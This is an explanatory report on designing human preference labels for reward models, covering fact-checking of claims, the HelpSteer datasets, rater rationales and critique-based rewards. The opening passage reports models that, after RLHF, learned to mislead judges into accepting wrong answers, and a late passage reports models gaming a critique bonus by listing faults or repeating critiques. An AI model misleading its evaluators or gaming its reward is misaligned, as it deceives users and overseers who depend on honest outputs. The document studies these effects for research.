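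The critics repeated the training with the Arena-based reward, but gave both models the whole passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the model did not learn to fool the reward model. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model still didn't earn higher rewards by becoming less accurate. Missing information therefore explains why the model could not improve, but doesn't fully explain the original result. The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups and had no people judge the outputs.

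Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the passage from the reward models because real raters rarely have time to check a long source. They add that many developers cut long inputs, and that their own experiment never rewarded deception directly. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and question only whether this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in normal practice.

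The criticism doesn't undermine the results about people, because they had the full passage and their mistakes don't depend on how the models learned to write that way. Experienced readers with a financial reason to be right accepted over 40% of wrong answers before RLHF and about two-thirds after it, when the arguments were smoother. The experiment also shows what can happen when the judge that sets the reward cannot check the evidence. The effect would probably differ in size for a developer whose models are given the relevant text. But a rater who chooses between two answers about medicine without opening a source is in much the same position as the reward model, which was not given the passage.

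### Helping raters find errors

Telling raters to look things up is not enough. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to use a search engine or Wikipedia, but they still marked far fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The crowdworkers earned 60 pence for each pair of texts, at a median rate of just over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to read both texts, check the facts and look for every other kind of error. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a trained pool of raters with incentives for accuracy. But three minutes was still too little for the people in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, who had relevant experience and a bonus for being right.

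People seem to notice false statements better with help from a language model than with a search engine alone. In *CANDY* (2025), people in four education groups judged 140 questions about Chinese misinformation. In every group, those using GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, did better than those using the search engine Baidu. On the 70 questions about events after the model's training data ended, GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time. People who used it were right between 74% and 83% of the time, depending on the group, and between 77% and 87% if it could also retrieve web pages. People therefore corrected some of its mistakes, but the best-performing group improved on the model's score far more than the worst-performing group did. These participants knew that their task was to find falsehoods, whereas a rater comparing two long answers has to decide which sentences to doubt.

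A language model can help find errors that human raters missed. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that human annotators had labelled as consistent with their source documents. A language model proposed possible errors, and people reviewed each one. They confirmed inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries, about a quarter, but could not settle some of the proposals. Any errors that both the earlier annotators and the model missed would still be in the data.

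Even people whose only task is to mark errors often choose different passages. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same set of longer summaries. On a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical marks, their marks scored 0.34, or 0.20 if they also had to name the same type of error. Two people can therefore mark similar numbers of errors but find mostly different ones. A developer might do better to send every marked passage to a fact-checker than to keep only those both people marked.

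NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project let raters use a search engine but not a chatbot. Given the evidence on AI assistance, this ban may well have made the labels somewhat less accurate, but it kept the chatbot's own mistakes out of them. Those mistakes can be hard to remove by averaging across raters, because everyone who asks the same chatbot may get the same false claim. Si and colleagues (2023), cited by Hosking and colleagues, found that people rely too much on a language model's explanations when these are convincing but wrong. A model that identifies a doubtful sentence and cites a source gives the rater something to check, unlike one that gives only a verdict.

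Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into single factual claims and checking each one separately. A rater would then see "The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1977" without the praise around it. This should reduce the influence of tone, though they did not test the method. It is slow for long answers and cannot catch true sentences that mislead through emphasis. It also doesn't help a rater who remembers 1977 and sees no reason to look it up, unless the task requires a source for every claim, even those the rater is sure of.

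## Asking separate questions about correctness, style and values

A label form is the set of questions that raters answer about a pair of responses. Its designer first has to decide which claims evidence could settle, because those are the claims raters should check.

### Which claims a rater can check

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, sorted 1,913 claims in this way. They took 85 questions about misleading stories from Japanese social media, such as whether it costs money to call an ambulance in Japan, and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven language models. A language model split the answers into single claims. Three professional annotators then judged every claim, with the question, the whole answer and up to ten web pages from vetted sites in front of them. They labelled its factuality as one of the following:

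- *Supported* (49% of claims): a page shows that the claim is correct.
- *Refuted* (13%): a page shows that it is wrong.
- *Not enough information* (29%): the claim states a fact, but the pages do not settle it.
- *Unevaluable* (9%): no evidence could settle it.

Annotators also labelled each claim's importance. A quarter of the claims were *main* claims, which directly answer the question. Most of the others gave related information, and 9% were irrelevant.

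A form with a single "cannot judge" button would merge claims that lack evidence with unevaluable claims, which evidence could never settle. Claims that lack evidence belong with the facts, because someone with better sources might still settle them. The unevaluable claims came in four kinds: judgements of what is good or what people should do, conditional predictions, a model's remarks about itself, and relative terms with no standard of comparison. A relative claim becomes checkable once the answer supplies a standard. For example, the claim that Japan spends "a large budget" on scholarships for foreign students becomes checkable if "a large budget" is replaced with "22.2 billion yen".

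The same rules sort the statements about smallpox.

| Statement | Kind |
|---|---|
| In 1977 the World Health Organization declared it gone | Checkable, and false |
| People from all over the world worked together | Checkable, and true |
| One of the kindest things humanity has ever done | Not checkable |
| She never needed the vaccine | Mixed: checkable once "needed" has a standard, such as the vaccination schedule since her birth |
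| Compulsory vaccination is what defeated smallpox | Mixed: a factual claim about causes that ten web pages probably would not settle |

Annotators are also likely to disagree about whether a mixed claim is a matter of fact or taste. Niwa and colleagues labeled a claim "unevaluable" only when all three annotators chose that label, and otherwise ignored those votes. Their 9% figure therefore leaves out every claim whose status was disputed. A developer who wants to separate facts from taste should record those disputes, because they show where the instructions don't make the distinction clear.

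Two other annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on factuality for 94% of them and on importance for 96%. But the two annotators received the passage behind the original judgement. The 94% agreement therefore shows that people read a given passage in the same way, but it is weak evidence of whether they would have found the same passage. Labels can also become outdated because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, so Niwa and colleagues recorded a date for each judgement.

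Each judgement took about three minutes and cost $2.50, or $7.50 per claim for three annotators. The answers contained about 11 claims each, so checking both answers in a pair would cost about $170. At that rate, checking the roughly 40,000 pairs in HelpSteer3 would cost almost $7 million. Checking only the main claims, about three per answer, would reduce this to around $1.7 million, plus the cost of deciding which claims are main, but would miss errors in the supporting details.

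A language model could do some of this work, but it may need to see each claim without the rest of the answer. When Niwa and colleagues gave one small open model the relevant passage, it called 54% of claims supported, but this rose to 93% when they added the question and the full answer. The added text made this model and the other three small models they tested much less accurate, while two larger commercial models lost far less accuracy. The experiment did not test people, but it fits Elangovan and colleagues' advice to have raters judge claims one at a time.

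### One overall choice or several scores

On the simplest form, annotators mark only which answer is better. These labels are cheap to collect and capture the trade-off a user would make between accuracy and everything else. They don't record the reason for the choice, so designers have been adding questions for years.

OpenAI's WebGPT (Nakano and colleagues, 2021) quoted web pages in its answers, and raters judged whether the quoted pages supported the claims. Raters didn't have to search for evidence themselves, but a claim could pass even if the page supporting it was unreliable. Raters for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow (Glaese and colleagues, 2022) chose the reply they preferred and, in a separate task, judged whether a reply broke a particular rule. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), raters marked false or irrelevant passages and separately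 noted missing information.

Two public datasets from 2024 include direct questions about truth. In MultiPref, raters chose the better answer for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then overall, but they had no question about values beyond harmlessness. In PRISM, participants from 75 countries rated a model's factuality, fluency, helpfulness, creativity, safety, range of viewpoints and fit with their own values. They also rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice.

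PRISM's factuality ratings record participants' impressions, so they measure perceived errors. They are also hard to check against other people's ratings. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that PRISM has one participant per conversation, so no two people rated the same item. If a participant rates an answer about vaccination low on both factuality and values, the answer may contain a falsehood, or the participant may have doubted its facts because they disliked its politics.

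### What HelpSteer's correctness score measures

An attribute rating is a separate score for one quality of an answer. The best-known public examples come from NVIDIA. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 37,120 answers, each scored by one of about 200 raters from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, which has 21,362 answers, about 1,000 raters and at least three raters per answer. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with helpfulness.

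| Score | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer, the four scores together account for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7% (0.8525 squared), so the other three add almost nothing. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone accounts for 89%. NVIDIA's team concludes that factuality mattered more in the second dataset because nearly all of its answers were coherent, and that length and complexity influenced raters less.

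Raters may well care about truth, but these correlations are poor evidence of how much. One reason is that the correctness score in both datasets also covers completeness, so an answer with nothing false in it can still score badly. In an example from the HelpSteer guidelines, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. One response just copies the passage's first sentence, which says that blue light is naturally present in light. It is scored 1 out of 4 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness, even though nothing in it is false.

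The instructions therefore make the two scores more likely to agree. They also tell raters to prefer a response that declines for lack of internet access to one that makes up facts, so raters who follow them will reward truth whatever their own priorities. But the guidelines also show raters that the scores can differ. In one HelpSteer2 example, the answers "No" and "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" both get 4 for correctness, but the longer one gets only 3 for helpfulness.

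The helpfulness and correctness scores may also reflect a single impression, which can be roughly tested using the agreement between raters. In the final HelpSteer2 data, agreement between raters on the same answer is 0.79 for each score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. By a standard formula, the average of three such raters has a reliability of about 0.92. If raters' mistakes on one score were unrelated to their mistakes on the other, the averages would correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same quality. The actual correlation is 0.94, which suggests that the mistakes are related, as they would be if raters based both scores on a single impression.

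That margin is small, but the original HelpSteer suggests the same thing more strongly. Each answer had only one rater, so nobody could measure agreement. In the first round of HelpSteer2, which used similar guidelines, agreement was only about 0.47. If HelpSteer's raters were equally inconsistent and their mistakes were unrelated, the correlation would have been at most about 0.47, but it was 0.85.

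A rater who scores an answer too high for correctness tends to score it too high for helpfulness as well. A halo effect would cause this, but so would a missed error. For example, a rater who doesn't notice a wrong year in a warm answer will reasonably give it full marks for both correctness and helpfulness.

The correlation could have risen from 0.85 to 0.94 without raters caring more about truth. Correctness scores were more spread out in HelpSteer2, with a standard deviation of 1.27 instead of 0.99, and a wider spread raises a correlation even if raters behave as before. The wider spread alone would have raised the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.90. Averaging over several raters removes some of the noise, which would raise it further. NVIDIA also excluded about half of the ratings it collected, including those from raters who often disagreed with others.

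The fall in verbosity's correlation with helpfulness has other possible explanations. HelpSteer's answers averaged about 500 characters, and longer ones were probably often more complete. HelpSteer2's answers were three times as long, so extra words added less. The correlation can also miss a preference for moderate length, because a verbosity score of 0 means as short as possible, 2 means about the right length and 4 means long-winded. If raters disliked both extremes equally, the correlation would be zero even though length mattered a great deal to them.

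The checkboxes on the HelpSteer2 form would be better evidence of how much raters care about truth, because "Contains incorrect information" and "Key information is missing" are separate boxes. Comparing the helpfulness ratings of answers with only one of these boxes ticked would show how much more raters mind a falsehood they notice than an omission. A developer can get the same benefit by replacing the combined score with separate scores for accuracy and completeness.

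### Putting truth before taste

Raters can consider several qualities in a fixed order instead of scoring each one. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026), raters saw a question, the reference answer and two anonymous responses. They could choose either response, a tie, or "both bad / cannot judge". They judged correctness first and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses were otherwise equal.

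In the weighted sum, this rule makes the truth weight so large that style matters only when the difference in truth is zero. The rater's choice then gives information about truth if the pair differs in truth, and about style otherwise. But the label "A is better" does not show whether the rater thought the pair differed in truth, so the form needs a second field for whether correctness or style decided the choice.

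Sun and colleagues used the protocol to audit an automatic scorer, not to collect training data. The scorer graded only final answers. In the four kinds of comparison that each used a single version of the question, raters agreed with the scorer 97% to 99.6% of the time and recorded a tie in more than a third of pairs. They can rarely have used style to break a tie, because they would then have disagreed with the scorer, which would have scored the pair as equal. Allowing ties seems to have kept style out of the labels more effectively than restricting when raters could consider style.

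These raters had the reference answer, so unnoticed errors were not a problem. But a developer who has a reference answer for every question hardly needs people to judge correctness. Under a strict order, a trivial error also outweighs any difference in quality. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT avoided this by letting raters prefer a much more helpful answer to a slightly more truthful one. A developer could instead put only the correctness of the main claims first, and weigh errors in side remarks alongside other considerations.

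A looser version of the same idea is to have annotators check quality first and then rank by personal preference. *TasteRoute* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for generated videos. Nine annotators rated each video as "reject", "borderline" or "accept" on four criteria (readable text, consistent motion, realistic subjects and fit with the request) and gave an overall verdict on whether it was acceptable. They then ranked up to six videos at a time by personal preference, with ties allowed. The team had trained them to recognise defects but deliberately gave them no training in aesthetics. The table shows how often two annotators preferred the same video, where chance would give 50%.

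| Pair of videos | Agreement |
|---|---|
| At least one annotator rejected a video | 83–85% |
| Both acceptable, but one with a flagged defect | 64–66% |
| Both free of flagged defects | 57–62% |

This pattern is consistent with the check capturing shared standards and leaving taste to the ranking, but it doesn't prove that. The same people did the checking and the ranking, so they may have seen more defects in videos they disliked. People also agree more when one option is much better, even on matters of pure taste, and some of the disagreement over good videos may be carelessness.

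Tam and colleagues never pooled the verdicts on acceptability, so one annotator could rank a video that another had rejected. That is sensible for a distracting flicker, which may bother only some viewers. The check would need one change for text, because a single rater with a good source should be able to fail an answer for everyone if it gives a wrong date.

### Choosing who answers and what they mark

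Separate groups of people can also rate truth and taste, as Coyne recommends. A reader's liking for the warm answer then cannot influence its score for truth, because someone else gives that score. NVIDIA's raters had no expertise in programming, so the HelpSteer2 team filtered out prompts that contained code. With separate groups, the team could have sent those prompts to programmers and still asked ordinary users about tone.

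The choice of raters affects the labels. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of the 10,461 comparisons. Jha looked at the 2,885 comparisons in which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The groups gave different verdicts in 23.6% of them and named opposite winners in 9.2%. Jha treats the 9.2% as a minimum, since requiring agreement within each group leaves the easier comparisons. Nobody checked the answers against a source, so we don't know which group was right. Across the full dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other half the time, so hiring experts without giving them a narrower question does not produce a reliable verdict.

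Raters who find a false statement can also mark it. Niwa and colleagues had annotators mark the smallest stretch of text that would have to change to make the whole claim correct, and mark each error separately. In the warm answer this is "1977". A second person can then verify the mark in seconds, and an editor can correct the error. Raters cannot mark an omission or a misleading emphasis this way, so those need separate questions. The mark may also miss what the writer got wrong, because an editor could equally correct the warm answer by keeping 1977 and changing the event to the last natural case.

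### A form for the smallpox answers

The following example form combines these methods and uses one group of people as readers and another as checkers. A developer would need to pilot it to find out whether raters can follow it.

1. Readers choose the better answer for the parent. They may also choose "tie" or "neither". The form then locks their choice.
2. Readers mark anything in either answer that they believed was false when they chose.
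3. Checkers receive the claims one at a time, in random order and without the surrounding answers. They sort each claim, judge the factual ones and attach a source, even if they feel sure. If a claim is false, they mark the error and write a correction.
4. Checkers read the parent's question and say whether each answer leaves out anything the parent needed.
5. An editor changes "1977" to "1980" in the warm answer. New readers choose between the corrected version and the blunt answer.
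6. The new readers say whether either answer expresses a moral or political view, and whether they share it.

Locking the choice matters because the question about false statements would otherwise prompt readers to go back and look for errors. Readers' answers to that question, together with the checkers' findings, separate several reasons that an ordinary label would merge.

| Reader's choice | Reader marked | Likely reason |
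|---|---|---|
| Warm | Nothing | Missed the error |
| Warm | "1977" | Saw the error and preferred the answer anyway |
| Warm | "1980" | Tried to correct a fact and got it wrong |
| Blunt | "1977" | Corrected a fact, perhaps with taste on the same side |
| Blunt | Nothing | Preferred the style or the values |

The comparison in step 5 helps with readers who chose the blunt answer and marked "1977". If 70% of readers choose the blunt answer in its original pairing and 40% do so after the correction, the wrong date accounts for about 30 percentage points. Readers don't have to explain their choices. The comparison only works when an editor can fix the error without changing the rest of the answer, which isn't possible when the whole argument rests on a false premise.

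The two answers contain five checkable claims, so step 3 would cost about $37.50 at the rate Niwa and colleagues paid. Few developers would spend that on every pair. Developers could instead use the full form on a random sample of, say, a thousand pairs and collect ordinary choices for the rest. They could then use the sample to estimate how often choices in the larger dataset are factual corrections.

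### Signs that a form is failing

Developers usually judge a form by how often raters agree. After reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that agreement is a poor guide to what has gone wrong, because five problems can look alike in the results. Each problem has its own remedy, as the smallpox form shows.

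| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error: a rater does not follow the instructions | A checker rejects 1980 without opening a source | Feedback or retraining |
| Ambiguity: the instructions leave the answer open | Checkers disagree about whether "she never needed the vaccine" is a factual claim | Clearer instructions |
| Impossibility: the material leaves the answer open | No available page settles what defeated smallpox | Better sources, or dropping the claim |
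| Subjectivity: the answer depends on the rater's values or beliefs | Checkers judge a claim about compulsory vaccination by their views on mandates | Clearer instructions or narrower categories |
| Identity: the wrong kind of rater answers | A reader pastes in a chatbot's choice | Removing that rater's labels |

Subjectivity is a fault only in the checkers' answers, so a developer who removes readers with unusual tastes will increase agreement but make the data worse. Harvey and colleagues cite evidence that managers often treat all disagreement as error and refuse to pay the raters involved, but withholding pay cannot fix an ambiguous question.

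Asking the same person again later helps to tell these problems apart. A reader who twice prefers the blunt answer, while others twice prefer the warm one, probably has a settled taste, but a reader who switches may be careless or have no real preference. Researchers seldom run this test. Only 56 papers in an archive of more than 80,000 on computational linguistics reported it.

Scores can also reflect qualities they are not meant to measure. After the editor corrects the date, the warm and blunt answers give the same year for the declaration. If raters still score the warm answer higher for the accuracy of its date, its tone is affecting their judgement of facts. Another warning sign is that raters' correctness scores match their own liking for the answers much more closely than they match other raters' correctness scores. A developer can check this only if the dataset keeps each rater's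 scores with an anonymous ID.

Agreement among checkers also cannot reveal an error that they all miss. Developers can test for such errors by planting known ones and counting how many the checkers find. The planted errors should resemble those that language models make. For example, smallpox was declared eradicated in 1980. Only checkers who weren't reading would miss the error if the text said 1492, but those who relied on memory would also miss it if the text said 1977.

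## Asking raters to explain their choices

Fixed questions collect only the reasons their designer thought to ask about, so some developers also ask raters for a rationale, a written explanation of their choice. In a rationale, a rater can identify the exact sentence they believe is false, so that someone else can check it. Rationales are weaker evidence of why the rater made the choice, because people are often poor at explaining their own choices.

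### Collecting rationales

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with human-written rationales. NVIDIA's raters scored two answers on the five HelpSteer attributes, chose the better one, and explained the choice in a free-text box, with little guidance on what to write. The rationales average about four sentences, and about half contain the word "because".

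In 7.6% of the rationales, raters did not say that one answer was better overall. Some listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing them, and some called the answers equal, although the form did not allow a tie. NVIDIA discarded these rationales to keep the format uniform. They would be useful to anyone studying raters' reasons, since they may be the only sign that a rater had no preference but had to choose.

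For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked raters for shorter rationales and banned vague statements, first-person phrases such as "I think that", and links used for fact-checking. These rules make rationales easier to process, but they remove information that would help separate facts from taste. "I find it gushing" becomes "it is gushing", which reads like a statement of fact. Without the link, nobody can tell whether a rater looked up a date or remembered it. A developer who wants to separate facts from taste should allow the first person and require a source whenever a rater calls a statement false.

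Asking raters for reasons can also change their choices. According to *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, raters who have to give reasons evaluate the answers more carefully. This probably improves the labels, but it also means that rationales from a small sample may not explain the choices of raters who never had to write one.

### Coding the reasons and checking them

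Before researchers can count raters' reasons, they have to code them, or sort them into categories. A procedure for preference data could have four steps.

1. Split each rationale into single reasons. The Qwen team had GPT-5 do this for HelpSteer3 rationales, inspected 93 of the results and found them faithful to the originals. The team deliberately dropped generic subjective statements, but a developer who is interested in taste should keep them.
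2. Give each reason one code: *factual complaint* (a statement is false), *omission* (something the user needed is missing), *style*, *values* or *other*. The last category includes broken instructions, such as a missed word limit, and reasons too vague to classify.
3. Note which reason the rater treats as decisive, if the rationale makes this clear. *R-Align* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model do this. The model identifies what decided a human expert's verdict (a factual error, a failure to follow instructions, or a problem of tone, formatting or safety) and ignores polite filler.
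4. Check every factual complaint against a source and record it as true, false or unsettled. Praise for accuracy needs the same check.

The coders in steps 1 to 3 can work without seeing the two answers, so their own opinion of the answers does not influence them. Most rationales are clear enough for this. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of language models as judges, people read 75 human rationales without the prompt or the responses and recovered the rater's choice from 99% of them. An automatic method, which tests whether one text implies another, agreed with the raters' choices only 82.7% of the time, so developers should check a sample of any automatic coding by hand.

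The following invented rationales are about the two smallpox answers.

| Choice | Rationale | Codes | Factual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "The other one says 1977, but the declaration was in 1980. It also gushes." | Factual complaint, style | True |
| Warm | "The short answer has the wrong year. Smallpox was declared gone in 1977." | Factual complaint | False |
| Warm | "It's kind to the child and gives the whole world credit. The short one skips how people did it." | Style, values, omission | Nothing to check |

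Two of the three labels look like factual corrections after coding, but only one still does after the check. The second rater sounds as sure as the first, and a developer who gave extra weight to every factual complaint would include the second rater's error. Reversing the second label would not be safe either, because the rater might prefer the warm answer even after learning the right date. It would be better to leave the label out of any measure of truth, or to show the rater the source and ask again.

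The first rationale gives two reasons for the same choice, and the rater might have rejected the warm answer for its gushing alone. The third rater does not mention the wrong year, and may have missed it or noticed it and thought it unimportant. A rationale that names an error proves that the rater had noticed it by the time of writing, but an omission is very weak evidence that the rater missed the error or didn't care about it.

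### What NVIDIA's raters wrote

To find out what the HelpSteer2 rationales were about, Wang and colleagues asked a language model a series of yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it discussed how truthful the responses were. They then grouped the answers:

- 90.1% of rationales mentioned something close to the dataset's own five attributes.
- 5.9% mentioned what the team called stylistic factors, such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness.
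- 1.4% mentioned sycophantic factors, such as agreement with the user's beliefs.

The team had told raters to focus on substance and took these figures as a sign that the guidance had worked. But the 90.1% covers much more than substance. The table shows the most common factors in that group.

| Factor | Share of rationales |
|---|---|
| Informative | 63.7% |
| Well written | 38.0% |
| Relevant | 36.7% |
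| Rigorous | 22.3% |
| Concise | 19.7% |
| Truthful | 16.0% |
| Well structured | 13.5% |
| Better supported | 13.3% |

Good writing, concision and structure are matters of style, so at least 38% of the rationales mention style, while only 16% mention truthfulness.

The language model judged only whether a rationale discussed a factor, and a rationale can discuss a factor without giving it as the reason for the choice. So even the 16% is not the share of choices that truth decided. In one example from NVIDIA's guidelines, the rationale begins by noting that both responses on photosynthesis are correct, then gives style and formatting as the reasons for preferring one. It discusses correctness, although correctness made no difference to the choice.

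Raters also knew which reasons NVIDIA wanted. They had just scored each answer on the five attributes, and their guidelines ranked instruction-following first and correctness second, ahead of formatting and clarity. They were supposed to choose "slightly better" only when the answers did not differ in correctness or instruction-following. A rater who just liked an answer could easily have justified the choice in the guidelines' terms, so the guidance may have changed raters' explanations more than their choices.

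The sample was also selective, because NVIDIA removed pairs on which raters differed widely and then analysed one rationale per pair, always from a rater whose preference matched the overall result. The figures therefore exclude the rationales of raters who disagreed with the majority, whether they had unusual tastes or were the only ones to spot an error.

Wang and colleagues counted keywords in the HelpSteer3 rationales and found words associated with correctness in 49.4% of them, coherence in 49.5% and verbosity in 31.2%. For science and mathematics questions, the correctness figure was 62.4%. That is plausible, but the correctness list is too broad to measure factual complaints. Its 21 words include "false", "wrong" and "inaccurate", but also "complete", "informative", "missing", "information" and "understand". A rater who called an answer "easy to understand" would count as having mentioned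 correctness.

The counts also depend on the method. NVIDIA applied the same list of correctness keywords to the HelpSteer2 rationales in both papers, but reported 12.9% in the first and 67.7% in the second. The second figure is much closer to the 61.4% obtained with the language model, so the first is probably a mistake or a different kind of count. Longer rationales are also more likely to contain a keyword. HelpSteer2 rationales average 483 characters and HelpSteer3 rationales 215, so the drop from 67.7% to 49.4% in HelpSteer3 does not mean that raters cared less about correctness.

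The two datasets contain tens of thousands of human explanations, but neither analysis checked whether the complaints were true. It is therefore impossible to tell from the published figures how many choices were valid factual corrections.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

People can give sincere reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. Instead, they described nonexistent differences between the pairs.

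Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether something similar happens with preference labels. Fifty people each compared pairs of AI responses and then went to a new page to justify each choice. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. Their justifications after unnoticed swaps were as long as their ordinary ones and took as much time to write.

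One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected response, which calls Lucifer a planet. The participant praised this response for "specific and accurate information". A coder would have recorded a judgement about accuracy, even though the response was wrong and the participant had originally rejected it.

The 91% probably overstates the problem for ordinary labelling. The justification page didn't show the two responses side by side, as a labelling form normally would, so participants had to remember what they had chosen. Some traced their reasons to the original choice without reporting the swap, and others may have noticed but assumed the website was right. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of their preferences may have been weak. But the experiment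 still shows that people can readily write a convincing rationale for a choice they never made, so a fluent rationale is not evidence that the rater had a reason.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It used Community Alignment, a dataset in which raters chose among several answers and some explained their choice. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text data down into a small number of recurring features, had already identified typical differences between the answers without access to the explanations. On average, four features were active in each pair. A language model then judged whether the rater's explanation mentioned any of them. It found a match for 60.4% of 5,000 explanations, compared with 33.3% when given four random features that were not active in the pair.

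Raters were therefore often describing real differences between the answers, unlike the shoppers with the stockings. For example, one rater liked a list because it made a planned cycling route easier to follow, and the matching feature was the use of an itemised list. But a third of explanations matched even irrelevant features. If we assume that genuine matches are always detected and that all other explanations match by chance a third of the time, about 41% of explanations were genuine matches.

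A match also doesn't show that the feature caused the choice. The active features describe how two answers differ, and a rater can mention a real difference that didn't affect the choice. The matching rule ignored direction, so an explanation that praised a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". But a failed match doesn't show that the rater was wrong, because explanations are often brief and a few dozen features can't cover every reason.

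The comparison is least informative about factual corrections, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. They did this partly because the text representations they used are unlikely to capture correctness. The 60.4% therefore mostly reflects format, topic and outlook. There is no comparable figure for complaints that an answer is false.

Raters' poor self-knowledge matters less for factual complaints than for reasons of taste. If a rater says that an answer gives the wrong year, a checker can verify the year, and a valid complaint can be used to correct the answer even if the rater really rejected it for its tone. But if a rater says that an answer is too sentimental, no source can confirm that this was why they rejected it. The best available test is to change the tone, keep everything else the same, and see whether the rater's choice changes.

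### Training reward models on human rationales

A reward model trained on rationales might learn both which answer won and why. In the first large test, however, the rationales made results slightly worse. Wang and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to compare two responses by writing a HelpSteer2 rationale and then naming the winner. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better of two answers. The same model trained to name only the winner scored 90.0.

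| RewardBench category | Rationale and winner | Winner only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.4 | 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 82.2 | 80.0 |
| Safety | 90.9 | 93.1 |
| Mathematics and code | 84.9 | 90.9 |

Most of the gap comes from mathematics and code, although the HelpSteer2 team had filtered out prompts that contained code. The rationales helped on difficult chat, which NVIDIA considers closest to its training data. The team suspects that a model can work out why one response is better more effectively on its own than by following human explanations. It also warns that the dataset was small, at about 6,600 pairs, and that raters wrote their rationales without much structure.

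More recent work has had better results by letting the model write its own critique and rewarding it for making the same points as a human. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the flawed critiques that often accompany a model's correct choices. A small open model trained specifically to judge answers gave flawed critiques for 44% of its correct choices. With only two possible answers, a model can often pick the right one by luck or from a superficial cue.

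Their reward for each judgement is

- −1 if the output has an invalid format,
- 0 if the model picks the wrong answer,
- 1 + λ × M if the model picks the right answer.

M is 1 if the model's critique is similar enough to the human one and 0 otherwise, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bonus. To measure similarity, GPT-5 mini extracts the main points of both critiques. It then combines the share of the model's points that the human also made (precision, P) with the share of the human's points that the model made (recall, R):

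F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The model's critique receives the bonus if its F1 is above 0.5. Suppose the human makes two points and the model makes three. If they share one point, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the critique receives no bonus. If the critique includes both human points, F1 is 0.8 and it receives the bonus.

The human critiques added information. The team marked 49 model critiques by hand as correct or flawed, then tested GPT-5 mini on them. It was right 49% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was correct, and 86% of the time when it instead measured similarity to the human critique.

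Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs came with human critiques, so a second model learned from these to predict the bonus for the rest. The bonus improved the smaller reward model on all seven benchmarks, raising its average from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the higher average as 64.8%, which does not match its seven scores.) The team also used this reward model to train a language model. Four AI judges preferred its answers to those of a model trained without the bonus by 52% to 39%, with the rest ties. Its answers were also shorter.

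Models also learned to exploit the bonus. When the team rewarded recall alone, the model listed as many faults as possible to cover whatever the human might have said. In long runs with the F1 score, it kept repeating the same critique. The team had to tell the scoring model to check for repetition first.

The Qwen team's *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses a stricter rule, which multiplies the reward for the choice by a score for the reasons. A model that picks the right answer but gives none of the human's reasons gets 0, compared with 1 under the previous formula. The reason score is also higher if the matching reasons come first. Compared with rewarding only the choice, this rule raised accuracy by 3 points on RM-Bench, to 87.1%, and by 7 points on JudgeBench, to 82.0%. Both benchmarks test whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

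One of the team's examples shows that checking the reasons for a choice can reveal differences that the choice alone does not. A user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same response as the human expert. The smaller o3-mini cited the words "Under 100 Characters" in the response's heading, while o3 checked the lengths and found that the other response broke the limit. Only o3's check would have caught a false heading. Even the best models tested gave only about 40% of the human reasons, though some of the models' other reasons may also have been valid.

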